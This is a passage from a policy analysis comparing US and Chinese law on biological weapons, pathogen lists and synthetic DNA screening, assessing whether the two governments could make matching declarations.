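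### Do the bans reach the state's own programme?

Section 175, the general ban, begins with "whoever" and has no exemption for officials. Section 175b exempts "duly authorized United States governmental activity" from its ban on possession by restricted persons, and section 175c exempts work under the authority of the health secretary. The lack of a similar exemption in section 175 suggests that Congress meant the general ban to apply to federal employees too, so a scientist who built a biological weapon in a government laboratory could in principle go to prison.

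In practice, the law would do little to restrain a programme that the President had ordered, because prosecutors answer to the President. The defendant would also argue that the work was "protective". Biodefence laboratories sometimes make small amounts of dangerous material to test detectors or vaccines, and the law permits this.

China's ban is worded just as generally, and the Criminal Law allows courts to convict organisations, including state organs. However, Article 87 of the Biosecurity Law leaves the armed forces' biosecurity activities to separate rules, which the Central Military Commission makes in line with the law's principles. The commission publishes few of its rules, so outsiders can't tell how it applies the ban. Article 11, as translated in the National People's Congress' *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), also includes military agencies in the national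 body that coordinates biosecurity policy.

A declaration about state conduct should therefore cite Article I of the BWC rather than either law.

### Weapons designed with AI

Neither country's ban mentions AI, but both almost certainly cover biological weapons designed with it. The BWC applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the Chinese definition repeats the idea. The American definition of a biological agent includes "bioengineered" and "synthesized" components of microorganisms. A new virus with a computer-designed genome would still be a biological agent once someone made it.

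The parties to the BWC have supported this reading for years. At the 2011 review conference, a meeting held about every five years to assess the treaty, they declared that Article I applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields of science. Alexanian and colleagues add that international law is generally neutral about technology. They cite the International Court of Justice, which held in 1996 that the law on the use of force applies to all weapons. They are writing about synthetic DNA, but their argument applies equally to AI.

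It is harder to say whether the bans cover a design that exists only as a computer file. If the designer intends to build the weapon, creating the file probably counts as "developing" one, and American prosecutors could also charge an attempt or a conspiracy. Without that intention, a genome sequence on a hard drive is information, and neither country's ban clearly covers it.

The bans also do little about the company that supplied the AI model. Both countries punish people who knowingly help someone make a weapon. In the United States, section 842(p) of Title 18 also makes it a crime to distribute instructions for weapons of mass destruction intending that they be used in a violent federal crime, or to give them to someone known to intend this. A developer that carelessly releases a model normally has neither that knowledge nor that intent, so these laws don't give either government a basis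 for declaring that AI companies must prevent misuse.

### The yearly reports

BWC parties created the confidence-building measures (CBMs) in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. Each party should report by 15 April on the previous calendar year. The commitment is political, no one audits the reports, and only about half the parties file one in a typical year. The forms run from A to G, without D, which covered contacts between scientists until the parties dropped it in 2011.

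| Form | What a government reports | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | Where the most dangerous pathogens may be, and who runs the sites |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes, their funding and their facilities | The declared size and aims of military work |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Events that might otherwise look suspicious |
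| C | Policy on publishing relevant research | Whether defence scientists publish their results |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | What the government considers its implementing law, and whether it has changed |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | The official history |
| G | Facilities that make human vaccines | Legitimate plants with equipment that could be misused |

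The United States has filed BWC reports since 1987 and published them since 2010. China began filing in the late 1980s and has repeatedly said that it files on time, for instance in the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in 2008*. It has generally restricted its reports to other BWC parties, so American officials can read them but independent researchers usually can't. China would lose little by publishing its reports, and doing so would make its declaration more credible.

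Form E is the most useful form for matching declarations. It has separate rows for the weapons ban, exports, imports, and biosafety and biosecurity, and in each row the government states whether it has amended its rules in the past year. If the United States and China each declared that they would keep their bans, each could report any change on this existing form.

Form F, which covers past programmes, is more delicate. The United States had an offensive programme until 1969. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on National Implementation Measures* (2003) said that China had never developed, produced or stockpiled biological weapons. The United States questions China's compliance record and China defends it, so a declaration that mentioned the past would revive that dispute.

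The reports depend heavily on what a government chooses to include, so one that looks complete can leave out the work that would most worry another country. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small production plant made from commercial parts. Officials said both projects were defensive. Critics replied that the government should have declared them in its CBM reports and had not.

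### Official positions in 2026

China published a white paper on arms control in November 2025, its first on the subject in twenty years. Its general position on biological weapons has been consistent. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for the complete prohibition and destruction of all weapons of mass destruction. China has also long supported a legally binding protocol to verify compliance with the BWC. Negotiations on one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and the ministry still expresses regret at their failure.

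On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The administration does not appear to have published a technical design. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in favour of the idea, reports that State Department officials speaking in Geneva later described specific uses. The essay itself proposes using AI to search genetic databases, scientific papers, purchasing records and environmental samples for signs of a weapons programme.

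Software of this kind might well help analysts notice an unusual pattern of purchases, but it could not settle whether the purchases had a peaceful purpose, which is the test under Article I. China would also have to trust whoever built the system and chose its data, and Beijing seems unlikely to accept an American model's assessment of a Chinese laboratory. The proposal is too vague to support matching commitments, except perhaps a promise to discuss it.

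The main multilateral talks take place in a BWC working group in Geneva, which the parties set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include CBMs, verification and national implementation. The group works by consensus, and it failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded. It made only modest progress in February 2026.

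At the August session, the American delegation raised questions about describing verification as "legally-binding" and proposed deleting a sentence about the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record by the analyst Richard Guthrie. The guidelines are voluntary principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Tianjin University developed them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a network of science academies, with State Department support, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. China had wanted the working group to "endorse" the guidelines and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". If Washington now objects to acknowledging guidelines it once supported, a US-Chinese declaration would be safer without a reference to them.

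At the August session, delegates also replaced an ambiguous word that had been in the English text since 2011. Earlier review conferences had encouraged parties to report on peaceful cooperation "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. The other five official versions, including the Chinese, all clearly meant every two years.

By the end of the session, delegates had provisionally agreed on the CBM section and on nearly all the points that future verification talks might cover. About 93.5% of the draft had at least informal agreement, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails, and export restrictions were among the hardest questions left, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted. Leonardo Bencini, the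 Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal. The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The United States and China could each make a declaration about their existing laws without waiting for either meeting.

### The result of the four-question test

The US and Chinese bans both apply to individuals and companies throughout each country, regardless of who funds their work. They restrain the state much less reliably, and China's armed forces follow separate rules.

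The US and Chinese bans match very closely in the conduct they cover, because both countries took their test of purpose from the BWC. Both bans cover developing, making, acquiring and possessing biological weapons, with or without AI, and knowingly helping someone else to do so. The doubts about crops and early development concern China's criminal penalties rather than the prohibition in Article 61.

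Both countries can impose long prison terms for violating their bans on biological weapons. China allows the death penalty in more situations than the United States does, but a declaration need only state that violators face serious criminal penalties.

The two countries match least well in what outsiders can see. Both publish their laws. American courts have also published convictions, beginning in 1995 with two members of a Minnesota militia group who had made ricin. Published Chinese cases under the equivalent articles appear to involve mostly ordinary poisons, and China's CBM reports are not generally open to the public.

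The answers for the US and China are similar enough for each government to declare that its law prohibits anyone from developing, making, acquiring or possessing biological weapons by any means, including with AI, and that it will keep this prohibition in force. They don't support the claim that both governments report publicly on how they enforce it.

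## Comparing the official lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins

A commitment to control who may hold or work with "dangerous agents" needs a list, unlike the ban on biological weapons, which depends on purpose. Without a list, each government can decide which agents count. Both countries already publish several lists, but officials wrote them for different uses, so they differ in length and sometimes rank the same pathogen differently.

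### What each list is for

| List | Who maintains it | Latest version | What listing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent lists (human, overlap, animal, plant) | Health and agriculture departments | In force since January 2025 | Registration, security checks on staff, approval of transfers, inspections |
| US Commerce Control List, agent entries | Commerce Department | Amended as needed, often after Australia Group decisions | Export licence |
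| China's human pathogen catalogue | National Health Commission | August 2023 | Minimum laboratory level, official approval for the riskiest work, packaging rules |
| China's animal pathogen catalogue | Agriculture ministry | 2005; draft revision of 2024 | Minimum laboratory level and official approval |
| China's dual-use export control list, agent entries | Commerce Ministry, with other agencies | In force since December 2024 | Export licence |
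| Australia Group common list | Member governments, by consensus | March 2026 | Nothing until a member puts it into its own law |

The US select agent lists govern possession. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* has 63 entries, counting named subtypes separately. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten animals or plants, and the two share an "overlap" list of agents that threaten both people and animals. The legal test for the HHS list is whether an agent could "pose a severe threat to public health and safety". Some agents are marked "Tier 1" and are subject to extra requirements.

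US law requires the departments to review the lists every two years, as APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) explains, but changes take longer. The health department's latest changes, in CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024), followed proposals made in 2020 and 2024 and took effect on 16 January 2025, together with the agriculture department's. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), the departments removed five agents: three species of *Brucella* bacteria, African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen. They also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1.

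The Commerce Control List covers exports of many kinds of goods. Its entries for pathogens and toxins largely follow the common list of the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items and includes the United States but not China. The Commerce Department changes its entries when the group changes the common list, as it did in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024).

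China's human catalogue is mainly a laboratory safety document. It implements the Biosecurity Law and a State Council regulation on pathogen laboratories, according to the National Health Commission's notice of 18 August 2023, which also repealed the previous edition, from 2006. The regulation sorts microbes into four classes:

- First class: microbes that can cause very serious disease, and microbes that China has never found on its territory or has declared eradicated.
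- Second class: microbes that can cause serious disease and spread fairly easily.
- Third class: microbes that can cause disease but usually do no serious harm, spread to a limited extent, and have effective treatments or preventive measures.
- Fourth class: microbes that do not normally cause disease.

The regulation calls the first two classes "highly pathogenic". The numbering runs opposite to the risk groups familiar to American scientists, in which group 4 is the most dangerous, so translating "first class" as "Risk Group 1" would reverse the meaning.

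The catalogue also sets the minimum laboratory level for particular tasks with each microbe. Microbes in the same class can require different levels for the same task. The 2023 catalogue requires the highest containment level for growing 20 of the 29 viruses in the first class, and the next level down for growing the other nine.

The agriculture ministry's catalogue of animal pathogens is much older, dating from 2005, and uses the same four classes. A 2008 ministry notice barred level 1 and 2 laboratories from work with highly pathogenic animal agents. Level 3 and 4 laboratories need approval from the ministry or a provincial veterinary authority. The ministry released a draft replacement for the catalogue on 16 January 2024. *China Catalogue Animal Pathogenic Microorganisms Update* (2024), a page by the consultancy Cisema, still described it as a draft in March 2026, so a declaration should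 probably cite the 2005 list for now.

China's unified export control list for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, also includes biological agents. According to the Commerce Ministry's introduction to the list, it replaced the separate lists attached to earlier regulations, including the one on biological items. That older list covered human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins and related genetic material. The ministry told reporters in November 2024 that the merger left the scope of control unchanged, at about 700 items of all kinds.

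Article 62 of the Biosecurity Law requires a list of organisms and toxins that would be the closest Chinese match in purpose to the select agent lists, but no separate list under that article appears to be public.

### Counting the viruses that both countries list

A simple count shows how far the American human and overlap lists agree with China's human catalogue. Anyone can repeat it with the published texts:

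1. Use the US lists in force since 16 January 2025 and the Chinese catalogue of 18 August 2023.
2. Take only the viruses on the US human and overlap lists, and count each virus or subtype that has its own line. This gives 25 entries, 21 from the human list and four from the overlap list.
3. Look for the same English name in the Chinese virus table, ignoring differences of spelling and the change from "monkeypox" to "mpox". Match a natural subtype to the entry for its virus, but match an engineered or reconstructed virus only if an entry names it.
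4. Record the Chinese class. If no entry names the virus, record it as "not named", even if a broader entry might cover it.

| Result in China's catalogue | Number | Entries on the US lists |
|---|---|---|
| First class | 19 | Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, Eastern equine encephalitis, Ebola, Lassa, Marburg, monkeypox, Guanarito, Junín, Machupo, Sabia, tick-borne encephalitis (Far Eastern and Siberian subtypes), Kyasanur Forest disease, Omsk haemorrhagic fever, variola major, variola minor, Hendra, Nipah, Venezuelan equine encephalitis |
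| Second class | 2 | SARS-CoV, Rift Valley fever |
| Not named | 4 | Chapare, Lujo, reconstructed 1918 influenza, SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 chimeras |

Of the 25 American entries, 21 (84%) appear in China's two highest classes. China requires at least a level 3 laboratory to grow any of them. The United States puts five viruses from the human and overlap lists in Tier 1 (Ebola, Marburg, Nipah and the two forms of variola), and all five are in China's first class.

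The overlap is much smaller in the other direction. China's top two classes contain 74 virus entries, and only 20 of them match a virus on the US human and overlap lists. (The count is 20 rather than 21 because China has one entry for tick-borne encephalitis virus where the United States has two.) Yellow fever virus, street rabies virus, HIV, poliovirus and SARS-CoV-2 are all highly pathogenic in the Chinese catalogue, but none is a select agent. There is good reason to include HIV in a laboratory safety catalogue, because an accident can infect a worker, but less reason to include it in a list that decides who must register with the government. If China made a declaration covering "all agents that Chinese law treats as highly pathogenic", the United States could not truthfully match it.

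### Where the names and classes mislead

Even when both countries list a virus under the same name, they may not control the same thing.

| Agent | United States | China | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeypox virus | Excludes Clade II | First class, as "Mpox virus", with no exclusion by clade | Named, with no exclusion |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus | Only subtypes IAB and IC | First class, with no limit by subtype | Named, with no limit by subtype |
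| Tick-borne encephalitis virus | Far Eastern and Siberian subtypes | First class; also covers the Central European form | Far Eastern subtype only |
| Chapare virus | Human list | Not named, but a first-class entry for "other Tacaribe viruses" may cover it | Named |
| Lujo virus | Human list | Not named | Named |
| Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | Human list | Not named | Named |
| SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 chimeras | Human list | Not named; rules on recombinant viruses apply | Not named; the clause on modified organisms probably applies |

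Chapare and Lujo seem to be missing from the Chinese catalogue mostly because its 2023 edition updated a 2006 text written before either virus was discovered. The United States added both viruses, along with SARS-CoV, in CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). Chapare belongs to the South American group called the Tacaribe complex, so a Chinese regulator could probably treat it as first class already, which would raise the overlap to 22 of 25.

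The 1918 influenza virus is a harder case. The Chinese catalogue puts influenza viruses other than H2N2 in the third class. Read literally, this entry would place a reconstructed 1918 virus, which is an H1N1 strain, in the same class as seasonal flu. Chinese officials would presumably reject that reading, because the catalogue's notes require a national expert committee to review any work that might create a highly pathogenic agent, but the drafters of a declaration should check with them.

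Virus families are a poor basis for matching because taxonomists revise them. The 2006 edition of China's catalogue put Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus in the bunyavirus family, and the 2023 edition puts the same virus in the nairovirus family. The catalogue gives English names for viruses and Latin names for bacteria, so drafters can match individual agents without relying on families. However, agent names can also become political or inconvenient to change. The US health department considered replacing "monkeypox virus" with "mpox virus" in its latest revision and decided to keep the old name.

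It is also risky to use the Chinese classes as a measure of danger. The catalogue has no bacteria in its first class and puts *Bacillus anthracis* and *Yersinia pestis*, both Tier 1 agents in the United States, in the second. A declaration limited to "first-class pathogens" would therefore leave out the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. "Highly pathogenic" is the safer Chinese term because it covers both classes. It still misses *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis*, another Tier 1 agent, because China lists only *Bacillus cereus* in general, in the third class.

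The two countries' lists of animal pathogens overlap closely, even though the Chinese list is old. Of the 13 entries on the American list, all but lumpy skin disease virus and *Mycoplasma capricolum* have a counterpart in China's two highest classes of animal pathogens. China still places African horse sickness virus, which the United States dropped from its list in 2025, in its highest class.

The lists match much less closely on toxins and plant diseases. The American human list includes nine toxins or groups of toxins, such as ricin and saxitoxin. China's pathogen catalogues cover microbes, not toxins, so the drafters would have to cite its export control list, or its rules on chemicals for ricin and saxitoxin. The United States also lists six plant pathogens. China's nearest equivalent is a list of quarantine pests for imported plants, which restricts what enters the country rather than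 who may keep a sample. A statement that "both governments control possession of dangerous pathogens and toxins" would be easier to defend if it omitted "and toxins".

### The Australia Group list as a neutral reference

The two governments could avoid choosing between their own lists by citing a third one. The obvious candidate is the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (27 March 2026). It covers 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins and two fungi, and the group keeps a separate list for plant pathogens.

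The Australia Group's list would work fairly well on content. It names 23 of the 25 viruses in the American count, missing only the Siberian subtype of tick-borne encephalitis and the SARS chimeras. It also names 22 of the 29 viruses in China's first class, four more than the American human and overlap lists do. The group keeps the list reasonably current. It added 14 human pathogens at a single meeting in 2003, as Yang reported in *Australia Group Adds 14 Pathogens to Control List*, and removed a virus in March 2026.

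China's export list appears to be closer to this model than the country's politics would suggest. The Commerce Ministry says it drew on international practice in compiling the list, and CISTEC, a Japanese institute that studies trade controls, found in 2025 that the list's numbering largely follows the European Union's. The EU list incorporates the Australia Group's controls.

China would still have reasons to refuse to cite the group by name. It is not a member and has no vote on changes to the list, so a declaration that referred to the list "as amended" would let other governments, mostly American allies, rewrite part of a Chinese commitment. China has also complained for years that such export control groups keep peaceful technology from developing countries. In December 2021, over American opposition, it won a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about these restrictions.

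*Mechanisms and Applications of Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025), by Wang, Sun and Zhang of Tianjin University, argues that DNA synthesis screening platforms built on American guidance carry US export control rules into other countries, and that China should build its own system. A Chinese official who shares this view would probably see a reference to the Australia Group as another way of importing foreign export rules, even if every pathogen on the group's list were uncontroversial.

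The two governments could still write a short list of agents that they both already control and attach it to their declarations without mentioning other lists that include them. This would take more work than citing an existing document, but much less than persuading China to endorse the Australia Group.

### The case against relying on lists

The main objection to all these lists is that they cover only known organisms. Wang, Sun and Zhang call list-based control "relatively static" and argue that gene synthesis increasingly produces organisms that are hard to classify, a trend that AI is speeding up. They want new tools to supplement lists and perhaps gradually replace them.

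American advisers reached a similar conclusion much earlier. According to the Tianjin paper, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, pointed out in 2006 that a list of agents assumes a direct link between an organism's taxonomy and its biological function. A synthetic organism can break that link, because it may have a new sequence that matches nothing on the list and still be as harmful as a listed agent. In 2018 the US National Academies also advised the government not to rely only on lists of pathogens. This agreement is useful to a drafter because neither side would have to accept the other's theory of the problem.

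The alternative is to control organisms or genetic material by what they do, which existing rules already do in part. The Australia Group list covers any genetic element that codes for a gene specific to a listed virus. For bacteria and fungi it adds a functional test, under which the gene must also be a significant hazard or be able to "endow or enhance pathogenicity". The group defines this as making an organism more capable of being used to deliberately cause disease or death, for example by raising its virulence or transmissibility. The United States adopted the group's clarifications on genetic elements in a rule published in the Federal Register (2023).

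The notes to China's catalogue take a different approach, which lets them cover organisms that no list could name in advance. If a virus is not in the table, the institution's own biosafety committee assesses it, and the national expert committee must also review the work if the virus is highly pathogenic. The notes also forbid combining the complete genomes of two different pathogens. If a scientist inserts genes from a highly pathogenic virus into a milder relative that can replicate, the laboratory must in principle apply the precautions for the more dangerous virus until it has shown that the result is harmless. The notes are provisional until the National Health Commission issues separate rules.

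Functional rules are better in principle, but they require someone to judge what an unfamiliar organism would do before anyone has studied it, and experts can disagree in good faith. Within one country, a regulator can settle the disagreement, but no such authority exists between the United States and China. If an American official said that a Chinese laboratory was working with an organism of "enhanced pathogenicity", China would probably reply that the organism was not enhanced, or not pathogenic, and the declaration would provide no way to settle the dispute.

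A list makes at least the first step easy, because a customs officer or foreign diplomat can check whether a name is on it without judging the science. It also helps prosecutors, since people need to know in advance what the law forbids. The objection to lists is correct about engineered organisms, but it justifies adding a functional clause, not leaving out the list. Even without such a clause, both countries' general bans would cover a new organism that someone made as a weapon.

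### What a declaration could cite

The most accurate arrangement would be for each government to cite its own published lists and attach the same short annex of agents that both already control. The drafters could start with the 21 viruses in the count and add bacteria such as *Bacillus anthracis* and *Yersinia pestis*. The annex should state that its entries are examples and do not limit the commitment. It would also have to follow the narrower rule where the two countries differ, so it would specify Clade I for monkeypox virus and subtypes IAB and IC for Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus.

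The remaining difficulty is that the lists change. If the two governments had published an annex in 2024 that included the three *Brucella* species, the American declaration would have become inaccurate on 16 January 2025, when the United States stopped treating them as select agents. China still classes *Brucella* as highly pathogenic. Fixing the lists at one date would only hide such a change, while referring to each list "as amended" would let either government shrink its commitment without telling the other. It would be better to refer to the lists as amended and have each government promise to notify the other when it removes an agent named in the annex from its list.

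## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order can use a list of dangerous pathogens to decide which orders to check more closely before shipping. This synthesis screening seems a good subject for matching declarations, because suppliers in the two countries sell much the same product and some in each country already screen voluntarily. The countries' legal requirements differ much more. The White House issued a binding screening policy in November 2026, but it covers only researchers who receive federal money. China does not appear to have a binding rule requiring suppliers to screen.

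### From order to shipment

Suppliers organise the work differently, but screening normally has five steps:

1. The supplier checks the sequence. A customer sends the order as a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA and RNA. Software compares the string with databases of known genes and flags any sequence of concern.
2. The supplier checks the customer. It confirms who is buying, which institution they work for, and whether they have a legitimate use for the material.
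3. If something looks wrong, a trained employee follows it up, for instance by asking the customer what the experiment is for.
4. The supplier ships the order if the answers settle the matter. Otherwise it refuses, and it may report the order to the authorities, which in the United States usually means the FBI.
5. The supplier keeps a record of the order, the customer and its own decision, so that investigators can later trace where the material came from.

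How closely suppliers check a customer has usually depended on what the customer orders. In a companion guide to its 2023 guidance, HHS recommended that suppliers verify a customer's legitimacy when an order contains a sequence of concern. It recommended the same for buyers of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, if the machine could produce such a sequence. It also recommended that customers who pass such material or equipment to a colleague check the new recipient.

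A screening rule also has to define a sequence of concern. The US government's first definition covered sequences that resembled a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else in the database. It exempted sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, since dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. "Regulated" meant on the select agent lists for domestic orders and on the Commerce Control List for international orders. An American supplier therefore screened a Chinese customer's order against a list that largely follows the Australia Group's.

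The alternative, as with whole pathogens, is a test based on function, which flags any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it comes from. For synthetic DNA, though, a company's software has to apply the test to every order.

### American rules from 2010 to 2024

The US government began with non-binding guidance. HHS published a draft in November 2009, received 22 public responses, and issued its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in 2010. The guidance asked suppliers to compare orders, in 200-nucleotide stretches, with the select agent lists and to keep records for eight years. HHS based that period on the statute of limitations for federal terrorism offences, which include violations of the biological weapons ban in section 175. Suppliers turned the guidance into industry standards, which they updated in 2017, according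 to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

HHS revised its advice in *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, published on 13 October 2023. The new guidance, which remained voluntary, covered RNA as well as DNA and addressed customers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as suppliers. It recommended that within three years suppliers screen stretches as short as 50 nucleotides. HHS also wanted screening to expand over time to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

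The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then tied federal research funding to this advice. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released on 29 April 2024, would require anyone who received federal research funds to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the government's screening practices. OSTP expected other research funders to adopt similar conditions.

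The Framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025) told researchers that they could meet the requirement by checking a supplier's website for a statement that the supplier followed the Framework. In one such statement, *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, Eurofins Genomics "self-attests" that it complies.

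The funding agencies were due to start applying the condition on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, the executive order on gain-of-function research required the government to revise or replace the Framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, said a new version would follow but did not explain what suppliers should do in the meantime, and no replacement appeared for eighteen months.

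### The standard due on 13 October 2026

Some accounts from autumn 2026 describe a new federal screening standard that took effect on 13 October. This standard is part of the 2024 Framework, not the policy that the White House issued three weeks later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025) had already listed 13 October 2026, exactly three years after the 2023 guidance, as the date on which the Framework's 200-nucleotide rule would change. The Center's *FAQs* gave the same date for the Framework's new definition of a sequence of concern.

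Ram (2026), writing in the legal news service Law360 on 2 October, described the change as a shift "from resemblance to function". The government had promised guidance on how to apply the standard but had not issued it.

The October standard probably had little practical effect. The order of May 2025 had already made the Framework's status uncertain, and the White House replaced the Framework on 5 November. A declaration that cited "the function-based standard in force since October 2026" would refer to a document the government has withdrawn.

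### The policy of November 2026

The replacement is the White House's National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the fullest account of its terms. Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

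The policy takes full effect in October 2027. That fits the 340-day schedule that 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported from the journal Science.

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 Framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Condition of federal research funds | Condition of federal research funds |
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | DNA, RNA and benchtop machines | DNA, RNA and benchtop machines | DNA, RNA and benchtop machines |
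| Length the supplier checks | 200 nucleotides | 200, falling to 50 by October 2026 | 200, until October 2026 | 50 |
| Proof of compliance | None | None | Supplier's own statement | NIST verifies tools and tests suppliers |
| Result of a breach | Nothing | Nothing | Possible loss of funds | Loss of funds, up to five years' ineligibility, possible fraud claims |

NIST will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. This means a technical agency will now decide whether to screen by resemblance or by function. NIST will also test the screening tools and the suppliers by posing as an adversary, instead of relying on statements like Eurofins'. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told Science that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress.

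The new policy is stricter on benchtop machines than the 2024 Framework, which governed their sale. It requires each machine to block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

The penalties fall mainly on the researcher's institution. NTI reports that a violation can bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal money, and that one researcher's breach can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. The government can recover three times its losses under the act, but only from someone who knew a claim was false or was reckless about whether it was. A university that bought from an unapproved supplier by honest mistake would be more likely to face a funding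 decision than a fraud case.

A supplier outside the scheme breaks no law. It loses only customers who pay with federal grants, and can still sell to companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals. The policy expresses hope for wider use, but NTI found no mechanism to enforce it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same criticism to Science, though he hoped the policy would lead suppliers to screen all their customers.

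Some older binding rules apply regardless of who pays. The select agent regulations cover nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and some that code for listed toxins, so a company that makes or holds them must register. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*, California adds requirements for some buyers in its two state university systems and for their suppliers. Neither set of rules requires screening nationwide.

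### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can reliably extend the screening duty to everyone. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that much commercial synthesis has no connection to federal funds but carries similar risks. The group asked for clearer authority to regulate it, possibly under the statutes that already support the select agent lists.

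The main Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), would give the job to the Commerce Department instead. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 29 January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. NIST would set up a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools. The executive branch would also have to review all federal biosecurity powers, plan how to fill the gaps, and start carrying out the plan within existing law.

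*Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, adds that the bill would provide for audits and adversarial testing and would cover every supplier that sells to American customers. A Chinese company that ships DNA to a laboratory in Boston would therefore have to comply.

The House has a bipartisan bill of its own, H.R. 10197. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants their sponsors to merge them. In NTI's preferred version, the duty to screen would also cover resellers, manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, and sales to foreign customers. Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screening tools against various sequences, including some designed with AI.

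A more modest House bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), would have NIST conduct research to support technical standards for screening, according to CongressDocket's summary. This would help any mandatory screening scheme work but could not replace one.

Many of the companies that a screening mandate would affect support it. An open letter published on 3 June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped organise the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that operates after their own, when a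 plan is turned into physical material, and they would bear little of its cost.

By mid-November neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 had become law, and NTI was already aiming for enactment early in the next Congress. That Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to introduce them again. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 lapsed this way. Even if a merged bill passed in the spring of 2027, a one-year deadline for the rules would fall in 2028. Until then an American president could not truthfully declare that US law requires all suppliers to screen.

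### What China requires

China's Biosecurity Law does not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and no ministry rule or mandatory national standard appears to either. Several general duties come close. For example, the ban on helping anyone obtain a biological weapon would cover a supplier that knowingly filled an order for one, but a supplier that filled the order without checking it would not clearly have broken any rule.

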